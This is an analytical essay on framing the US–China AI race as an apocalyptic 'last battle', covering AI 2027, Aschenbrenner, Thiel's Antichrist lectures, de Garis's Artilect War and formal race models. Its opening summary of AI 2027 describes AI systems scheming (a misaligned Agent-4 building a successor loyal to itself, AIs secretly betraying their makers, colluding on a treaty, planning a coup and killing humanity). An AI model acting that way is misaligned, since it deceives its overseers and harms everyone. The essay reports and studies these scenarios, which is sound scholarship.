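Kokotajlo and colleagues give their scenario of the race two endings. In the fall of 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while their rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

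In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. China's leader, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. Both countries then build huge robot arsenals on the advice of their AIs. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Humans celebrate, but the AIs have made the deal for their own benefit. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

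In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to designs whose reasoning its researchers can read. It loses its lead as a result, but the government has given it five times DeepCent's computing power, and it slowly pulls ahead again. When a safer AI lays out the options of doing nothing, making a deal with China, or racing hard under the slogan "We win, they lose", the President chooses to race.

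Before the two countries can go to war, DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly betrays China to the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a treaty that pleases everybody. In 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have been planning for years. A world government follows, with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the slowdown ending as a forecast, not a recommendation. They disagree with many of the choices people make in both branches, though they think slowing down was better than racing. The United States and China don't fight a last battle in either branch. They build up weapons, and then their AIs negotiate. The closest event to a decisive encounter is a committee meeting about whether to trust an AI system.

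The same team, which wrote the best-known story about the race, would like to call the race off, and in July 2026 it published the alternative it would prefer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team recommends a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the work over perhaps a decade. The team's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* delays superintelligence until 2040 and, in the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, involves "keeping the whole thing reversible".

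### One encounter, with lasting results

Aschenbrenner comes closest to describing one decisive encounter. He expects "a limited window before someone ahead will have irreversibly pulled away". In an interview he said the stakes included whether liberal democracy survives, whether the Chinese Communist Party survives and what the world order will be for the next century. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reads his forecasts as converging on "a single decisive event".

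Most of what leads up to that event is research and construction. Aschenbrenner thinks the tightest limit on the largest AI projects will be industrial capacity, above all the 100 gigawatts of power that a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would need. He worries that China has added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has altogether. Military force plays a smaller part. A country falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's datacenters while it still could, and in *AI 2027* the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese ones. Such attacks would be an attempt to interrupt the race, which ends when one side has much better machines.

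A decisive encounter also requires a clear leader. In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, dominates, but by the start of 2026 several companies were competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each a month behind. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", according to a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues cite. That has not happened so far, although the acceleration Amodei describes began only recently. If several companies stay within weeks of one another, none may ever be able to impose its terms on the others.

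The lasting result fits better, but in the race argument mainly the bad outcomes last, either a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow or extinction, whereas in Revelation the good outcome lasts forever. Aschenbrenner hopes only for "a semblance of stability" if the right side wins. Amodei does describe an "eternal 1991", but only as an optimistic possibility.

Aschenbrenner also expects bargaining. Once China knows it can't win, he would offer it noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. In Revelation nobody makes the beast an offer. Ohrmazd does offer Ahriman peace in the *Bundahishn*, but he does so before the war, when Ahriman can still refuse, whereas Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once China had nothing to gain by refusing.

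### No promise of victory

Rantisi, the Hamas leader, was sure enough of God's victory to wait for it until his great-grandchildren's time, but Aschenbrenner counts months because he is not sure his side will win. He calls China "a formidable adversary", fears that a narrow American win would be a "pyrrhic victory", and thinks the world relied too much on luck to get through the Cold War. Amadori and colleagues find that people who hold the race view generally don't predict with confidence that a democratic alliance will prevail, and that they present their proposals as ways to improve the odds.

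Superintelligence in some ways resembles the higher power in a last battle. It is far more powerful than human beings and wins without ordinary fighting, and in *AI 2027* it settles the world's future while people look on, much as the faithful do in Revelation. But God in Revelation has chosen a side before the battle starts. A superintelligence would serve whoever built it if they aligned it correctly, but otherwise it might serve nobody.

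In Paris, TIME watched former officials and researchers play through the second possibility in a simulation called Intelligence Rising. One team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and it wiped out humanity. The designers believe that AI is likely to be dangerous and wrote the rules accordingly, so the result reflects their views and is not evidence of what AI will do. Still, an AI that may destroy the side that deploys it cannot guarantee that side victory.

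### Ordinary rules

The race argument does lead people to ask for special powers. A DX rating lets AI projects go ahead of other customers. The Action Plan removes "onerous regulation", and Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". As a suspension of ordinary rules, all of this is fairly mild. Priority ratings are an established part of American defense procurement, and Republicans wanted less regulation long before they worried about Chinese AI.

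*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more serious charge, that *Situational Awareness* engages in "national securitisation". In the study of international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which makes measures people would normally reject seem legitimate. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that the world failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because governments framed them as threats to the nation more than to humanity. On this account, by presenting AGI as a matter of national security, Aschenbrenner helps to create the dangers he claims to describe.

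Parts of *Situational Awareness* fit the charge that the race to build AGI has the form of a last battle. Aschenbrenner writes that American laboratories have "a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". But he describes a race run "no holds barred" as a warning about what would happen if the lead shrank to two months, and he wants a longer lead partly to avoid such a race.

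Amodei sets limits on what his own side may do. Democracies should arm themselves with AI, but "carefully and within limits", because a small number of people could turn the weapons against the democracies' own citizens. He compares democracies to an immune system, which sometimes attacks the body. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his rule that democracies may defend themselves with AI, but not by methods that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

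That is very different from Müntzer's order to show no pity. But a rule written in advance may be abandoned in a close race. In *AI 2027*, officials draw up plans, without any theological motive, to take datacenters from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain.

### Balance of power with increasing returns

A proponent can explain the whole race without religion. Governments watch one another's strength because a much stronger neighbor can dictate to them and they can't be certain what it intends. The advantage from a single invention usually fades as others copy it. AI might be an exception because it helps people make better AI, so a lead can help produce a larger lead. Someone who accepts both ideas will see a finish line, long-lasting stakes and a reason to hurry.

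Aschenbrenner's case against an early treaty is reasoning of this kind. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. An agreement to keep almost no weapons, or one made while technology is changing quickly, is less stable because a secret crash program could overwhelm everyone who complied. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a few months' lead is decisive. He may be wrong about the importance of such a lead, but a specialist in arms control would recognize the argument and know how to attack it.

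The most obvious precedent gives him limited support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, yet it came nowhere near dominating the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to fight a preventive war. Superintelligence might remove the shortage by speeding up weapons production, but it would not by itself make a democratic government willing to use the weapons.

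Many of the proponents' statements fit both the secular and the apocalyptic readings, so more quotations will not decide between them. Watching what proponents do when the evidence changes would help more. Those who are reasoning about the balance of power should worry less about coming second if followers keep catching up within weeks, automated research runs into limits, or better models turn out to add little military strength.

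Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks the questions such a test would need: which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. A strategist should be able to say which answers would change the policy. Someone who took either a narrow or a wide gap as proof that the decisive hour had come would be thinking more like Müntzer when he saw the ring of light.

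By that standard, some of the best-known writers on the race look like strategists. Amodei changed his view of the pace after the acceleration and the OpenAI incident, and Kokotajlo's team replaced the single leading company in its story with three when the industry no longer matched it. The Trump administration is harder to classify, because it wants to win while most of its officials doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. It may have started with the conclusion and looked for reasons afterward, but ordinary commercial and military rivalry explains its position at least as well.

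A sharper way to test whether the AI race has the form of a last battle is to ask what would change if there were a reliable way to verify that neither side was racing in secret. A believer in a last battle would have no use for verification, because the enemy would still be there. It would remove much of Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty. Amodei already wants governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", and names verification as one of the main difficulties.

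## Who is the enemy in AI race and risk stories?

China is the usual enemy in arguments for racing to build AGI, and a treaty that the US and China could both verify might address that threat. But writers on AI have also described the enemy as a rival company, the AI itself, a failure of coordination, or the people who want to slow AI down. A treaty with China would not address most of these. The investor Peter Thiel, who described the last group as the enemy, fears where global agreements lead.

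In the final-battle motif, one side is good, the other is evil, and no settlement between them is possible. A writer can call something dangerous without calling it evil, as people do with avalanches. A writer may also rule out a settlement because of what the enemy is or because nobody could check compliance, but only the first reason fits the motif.

### China

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many similar statements. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. OpenAI told the White House that the right policies would help American AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic,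 authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

The division here is a moral one between democracy and autocracy, and it is real. The Chinese government imprisons its critics, and an American can prefer not to live under it for reasons unrelated to apocalyptic thought.

People in this camp want to sell American technology to China, which is harder to square with an absolute enemy. Nobody in the War Scroll trades with the Kittim. The chipmaker Nvidia opposes export controls on the ground that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

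It is also doubtful that China is running the same race. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI, and it has not brought the country's computing power under central control, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher whom Transformer interviewed, finds little "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in Chinese discussion. However, several Chinese companies say they want AGI, the government could change its plans, and all of this evidence predates the acceleration that Amodei reported in the summer of 2026.

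The two governments have also treated a settlement as possible. In 2026 they were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the Americans. At about the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He evidently saw no contradiction, and there may not be one, since people often negotiate with rivals they want to beat. Aschenbrenner objected to an early treaty because of the risk of cheating, which is an objection to the terms.

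### Demis Hassabis

The rival in the AI race was Google before it was China. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The project became OpenAI. Two years later, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to compete, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

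Altman's emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, presents them in order. The rival in them is DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought, and especially its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the staff that other organizations outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". Two months later, in reply to a question about how much to pay new employees, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

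Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk, went further in February 2018. She saw "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and thought it would be irresponsible not to try. Musk doubted that he could slow him down "in a meaningful way". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes this exchange from the court documents, along with an undated note in which Altman wrote, "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad."

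These emails contain plenty of fear but very little about anything Hassabis had done. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that they too worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". On their view, the danger comes from the power that whoever gets AGI first would have, and neither Hassabis nor Musk should be trusted with it.

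Companies routinely reach settlements with one another. They hire one another's staff, sign contracts and sue. The commitments that OpenAI's leaders and others made in response to Amodei's slowdown plan are a modest example, and they didn't require anyone to stop disliking a rival first.

### The AI itself

In the standard argument about AI risk, the AI has no feelings about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has other uses for the atoms in your body. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, so a machine powerful enough to take them would do so unless its makers had given it a reason to leave people alone. In the stock example, a superintelligence asked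 to make paperclips dismantles a city for the metal.

Yudkowsky spends much of the chapter warning readers not to imagine human motives in machines, and a machine without malice is a poor match for the devil. Revelation's dragon is guilty, so its punishment is just, but it would make no sense to throw a paperclip machine into burning sulfur as punishment. People could also have designed the machine differently, whereas they have no say in what the dragon in Revelation is like.

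The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people should regard such a thing in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series. He retells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until a bear killed and ate him. The director Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw in the bears' faces only "the overwhelming indifference of nature". Carlsmith accepts the warning that being gentle to a creature does not make it safe. But he doesn't want people to give up on gentleness, partly because AIs might be beings that people can wrong.

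Carlsmith was also answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had accused those who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating future minds as enemies because they differ from ours. Much of his answer depends on distinguishing strange values from violence. A machine that made paperclips on its own land would only be a strange neighbor, and liberal societies have long lived with people whose values they dislike. The machine in the story is a threat because it kills people and takes what they have. People may fight it for that reason, as they would fight any invader, without needing a theory of evil.

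Yudkowsky thinks human values are fragile, so that a powerful system with nearly the right values could still produce a worthless world. Carlsmith extends this argument to other people, who by anyone's own standards also have only nearly the right values. If small differences become catastrophic once someone can remake the universe, then a neighbor with a superintelligence could also produce a worthless world. Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust nobody and want to control everything. Musk's fear of Hassabis and Sutskever's fear of Musk are mild cases of this distrust. Carlsmith takes the conclusion as a reason to preserve tolerance and shared power. He may be right, but the fragility argument alone does not justify tolerance.

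An indifferent machine would have no grudge to prevent a deal. It would accept any bargain that got it more paperclips, and if it were about as strong as its makers, it might prefer a small guaranteed share to a risky fight. But a superintelligence that could take everything would gain nothing by trading for part of it, and people could not make it keep a promise, so settlement would be impossible.

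### Moloch

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked on *AI 2027*, asks why the world keeps so many arrangements that everyone hates. He gives the cause an enemy's name, Moloch, although it is not a person. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Ginsberg took it from a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each making $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, each makes $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off and makes $999, while the rest drop to $699. The others see what Steve is earning and switch theirs off too, and the lake is soon polluted again. Steve is selfish, but not unusually so, and punishing him would leave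 the next owner with the same incentive.

Alexander writes that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything". He personifies the system to show that nobody is running it. His examples include arms races, so the contest that Wang called a war with China would be another case of competitors acting in their own interest and all ending up worse off.

Nobody can negotiate with Moloch, but the fish farmers could get rid of him by signing a treaty among themselves, if someone can enforce it. Alexander doubts that ordinary agreements last long, because competition wears them down and new technology gives people more things to sacrifice. He ends by hoping for a superintelligence with human values, which could "kill Moloch dead". The metaphor now has a god on each side and a permanent victory, which makes it much closer to Revelation than the fish farm example was, although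 the enemy is still a set of incentives.

### People who want to slow AI down

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) has a section called "The Enemy". Its list includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety, all of which he considers names for a long campaign against technology and life. "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," he writes, and he promises to explain to people who hold these ideas that their fears are unwarranted. Elsewhere in the manifesto, though, he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had slowed it down, "a form of murder", which suggests that he blames people as well as ideas.

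In practice, Andreessen has fought his enemies with money and advertising. Transformer reports that a political fund his firm helped launch raised over $100 million for candidates who favor AI development. He is trying to win over voters and legislators, who can be persuaded.

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and several news organizations obtained recordings. In the first lecture, he said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave "Greta or Eliezer" as examples, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which takes the quotation from *The Washington Post*, adds that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's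 institute in 2005. In the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

Thiel used Yudkowsky once as an example of the Antichrist type and once as a foot soldier, but he did not say that Yudkowsky is the Antichrist, and he never settled on a candidate. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* quotes him considering and rejecting Bill Gates, and offering to hear out anyone who would sincerely argue that it was Trump. A spokesman later said that Thiel did not believe this.

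Thiel's description of the legionnaires is also inaccurate. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, which is much narrower than stopping all science. Bostrom's position is closer to Thiel's charge. He argued in a 2019 paper on dangerous inventions that humanity might survive some of them only with far stronger global governance and policing, but he did not call for stopping science there either.

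Thiel's reasoning starts from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where sudden destruction comes upon people who are saying "peace and safety". He infers that the Antichrist will promise both, and will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his views, connects this to AI. In this account, the Antichrist's global state will be stagnant and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, so people who would stop AI are helping to build that state. But anyone who warned of a real catastrophe and proposed global rules to prevent it would fit Thiel's description equally well, so it can't be used to tell false alarms from true ones.

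Thiel does not think all the alarms are false. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, lists AI and nuclear weapons among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear. The essay is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI, who Thiel thinks suspected the theologian Hans Küng, author of a plan for a global ethic. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reads the essay as an attack on people who would regulate technology and the climate, but the essay names no critic of AI.

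Lichtenberg's main complaint is that Thiel's theory closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with the Antichrist's legionnaires. He is right about the effect, which follows from Thiel's description of the enemy. In the *Bundahishn*, the good god offers peace and the evil spirit refuses, whereas Thiel's Antichrist is the one who offers peace. Under Thiel's theory, an offer of settlement therefore counts as evidence against whoever makes it, and a more attractive offer counts as stronger evidence.

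Thiel, however, gave his audience no formula for fighting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves. He also called the United States the natural candidate both for the Antichrist and for the katechon, the power that holds him back, and he admitted that his own companies had been "partially co-opted". Critics who call the theory self-serving have a point, since it puts regulators and tax authorities on the wrong side, but a purely self-serving theory would not have included his own company, Palantir. Still, he spoke fondly of a Cold War attitude in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

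The lectures draw heavily on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and legal theorist of Nazism who, as e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* notes, was obsessed with constructing the figure of the enemy. Schmitt held that a political enemy need not be morally evil, but the Antichrist is necessarily evil.

Living people can easily be cast in these roles. In the parody *My Antichrist Lecture* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander matched the seven heads of Revelation's beast with Anthropic's seven co-founders, found a blasphemous meaning in each of their names, and identified Andreessen as the Antichrist. He recalls that earlier interpreters had confidently given that role to Pope John XV, Napoleon and Saddam Hussein.

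### The Artilect War

The most literal last battle in writing about AI is a war among humans, with no devil. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted that humanity would fight over whether to create godlike machines. He called these machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects", and wrote about them as early as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He described the war in *The Artilect War* (2001) and in a 2008 conference paper with the same title.

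De Garis started from the human brain, which has about a hundred billion neurons, each with some ten thousand connections signaling up to ten times a second. He expected engineers to be able to store one bit on every atom by about 2020, which would let a handheld machine process information a trillion trillion times faster than a brain. The date was badly wrong, but his story depends only on machines becoming far more capable than people. He thought such machines might treat people as people treat mosquitoes, with "supreme indifference" to whether they survive.

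De Garis expected people to divide into two camps over whether to build artilects. Cosmists want to build them, as a kind of religion, and accept that the artilects may exterminate humanity. To a Cosmist, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. Terrans refuse the risk, and would eventually kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of other people. A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to avoid the conflict by adding artilect parts to their own brains. De Garis thinks this would make the conflict worse, because a grain of artilect material the size of a sugar crystal would far outthink the rest of the brain. Terrans would see such a person as an artilect in disguise, and would no longer know who was human.

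In de Garis's account, the war builds slowly. Household robots get better every year, and owners begin to wonder where it will stop. Political parties form around the question. Then people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans know that they must act before the artilects exist, because afterward they would lose, so they plan a coup against the world government and a purge of Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves. The war kills billions and nearly destroys humanity, though the Terrans were trying to avoid the risk that machines might destroy it.

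Terrans call Cosmists "speciecidal", killers of a species, and Cosmists call Terrans "deicidal", killers of gods. De Garis doesn't share their dualist view of the conflict and can't choose a side. He writes, "So publicly I'm Terran," and then, "Privately I'm Cosmist." He presents both cases as powerful, and he went on building artificial brains while warning against them.

His evidence for the war is thin. He reached the figure of billions by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but three wars chosen for their size are weak evidence of a trend. He also used to ask lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually close to half did. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he also noticed that most people were as torn as he was, and people who are torn are unlikely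 to fight a war of extermination. Musk and Larry Page, a founder of Google, had a version of the argument at a party, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by a commenter under *OpenAI email archives*. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Musk stopped speaking of him as a friend and helped to found a competitor.

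De Garis lay awake looking for a way to avoid the war and found none. He thought people had to choose between building artilects and not building them, and that the Terrans would have only a limited time to strike. Yet Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarized an earlier version in which the Cosmists leave for space and the Terrans keep the Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined something similar, but expected the peace to be temporary. A limit on machine intelligence that both camps could verify would also remove the reason for a first strike. De Garis considered a limit, but he thought military and commercial pressure would overwhelm it, especially with the United States and China competing to build smarter soldier robots. The war he predicted therefore results as much from weak enforcement of a limit as from the two camps' conflicting beliefs.

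### Where no deal is possible

| Enemy | Evil, or only dangerous? | Obstacle to a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Moral language about a real difference in government | Neither side can easily verify the other's compliance |
| DeepMind and Hassabis | Dangerous, as any winner would be | Ambition and mistrust |
| The AI itself | Dangerous and indifferent | None in principle, until it is far stronger than people |
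| Moloch | A set of incentives | Enforcement; a settlement that held would be the cure |
| Andreessen's enemies | Bad ideas, by his account | None; he hopes to persuade people |
| Thiel's Antichrist | Evil, with human helpers | An offer of peace is itself a warning sign |
| Cosmists or Terrans | Each side thinks the other monstrous; de Garis does not | A closing chance to strike first, and no way to police a limit |

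Thiel is the only author here who himself both divides the sides into good and evil and rules out a settlement because of what the enemy is. A superintelligence could be just as impossible to bargain with, but only because of its strength, which it would not have until somebody built it. Until then, everyone who has to agree is human, which is roughly why Yudkowsky wants a treaty now. But Thiel has taught his audience to suspect treaties meant to keep the world safe.

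## What happens to safety when a rival's victory is treated as disaster?

A team that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe will risk a catastrophe to prevent that victory, and its rival may then have to take more risks too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this attitude as a number called enmity and calculates how it affects the chance that a race to build AI ends in disaster. Each team in the model takes whatever risks make sense given what the others are doing, and none is wicked or careless.

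### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

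Suppose there are two teams, e is above 0, and both teams know that one of them leads by an amount D. The leader would like to take every precaution, but then the follower could win by taking fewer. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. A safe win is worth 1, so overtaking has an expected value of about s − D. Staying behind has an expected value of s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's safe win is worth to the follower. The follower will therefore overtake if

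s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e. With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

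The formula also implies that a larger lead and lower enmity can substitute for each other. If the follower's enmity is 1, the leader needs a lead of 0.8 to be as safe as it would be with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader no safer.

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. The leader cuts its precautions because of what the follower would do to avoid losing. If the United States is ahead, the safety of American AI therefore depends on how much the Chinese government dreads an American victory. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference ought to reduce that dread, but it would come only once China knew it couldn't win, when the dangerous part of the race would already be over.

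The model caps enmity at 1. Believers in a last battle might exceed that, since they could prefer the end of the world to the devil's rule over it. Raising enmity above 1 in the same calculation adds no danger, because a follower at 1 is already willing to give up all its precautions. A real follower could also bomb the leader's datacenters, but the model doesn't include that option.

A government can get close to 1 without believing in the devil. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Wang told Donald Trump the same year that America must win the AI war.

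The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety on a common scale, or therefore what value D has for OpenAI. The model also leaves out most of what governments and companies do about a dangerous race. Its teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterward, share safety methods or sign a treaty. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, whereas in practice some also make a product better. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements, all of which would change the game the teams are playing.

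### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, their formulas give no chance of disaster. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to drop a precaution, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether doing so would win the race, so it gains little on average. Adding competitors also raises the risk here, to 67 percent with five fully informed teams.

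These figures are averages over all the leads that chance might produce. If the leader discovers that it is far ahead, it becomes safer, because it can take every precaution and still win.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which competitors can change speed at any time. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, while pacing, in which a firm in the lead stops and waits for safety research to catch up, is the only stable outcome when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last. Hiding progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a secret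 lead before its rival can respond.

AI companies have competed for years and respond to one another constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to secrecy. It also gives some reason for hope, since the fear of a shared disaster can restrain firms that care only about profit. But the firms have to believe the disaster could happen, and a government that thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely has less reason to hold back.

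Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for three laboratories. Without a common limit on research, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With a limit, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting research, lowers the chance only to about 54 percent.

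Gan attributes most of the hurry to the prize for arriving first. This finding follows partly from Gan's assumptions, since Gan sets how much the laboratories want the prize at the level needed to make them race at the assumed speed. The starting figures also come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan's result about restraint by one company is still worth taking seriously. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

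### The case against racing

The usual argument for racing is that a country has to race because its rival will. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs that only rank the outcomes, and then revise those payoffs.

| Outcome | Value to a country, on the racing view | Value after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
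| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a two-sided race is worth less than this view assumes because it is dangerous, and that racing alone is also worth less because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else.

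Even with the revised numbers, a country never does worse by racing, since it does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore also depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that one country's decision affects the other's. If racing convinces a rival to race too, both countries drop from 3 to 1. (Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes a similar complaint about plans for a pivotal act.) They also point out that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. In that case a country might do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race, but they leave this open.

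They argue, in part, that solving alignment would not be enough. A dictator could still control an obedient machine, a frightened government could start a preventive war, and people might gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing it. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and public argument, which are hard to speed up.

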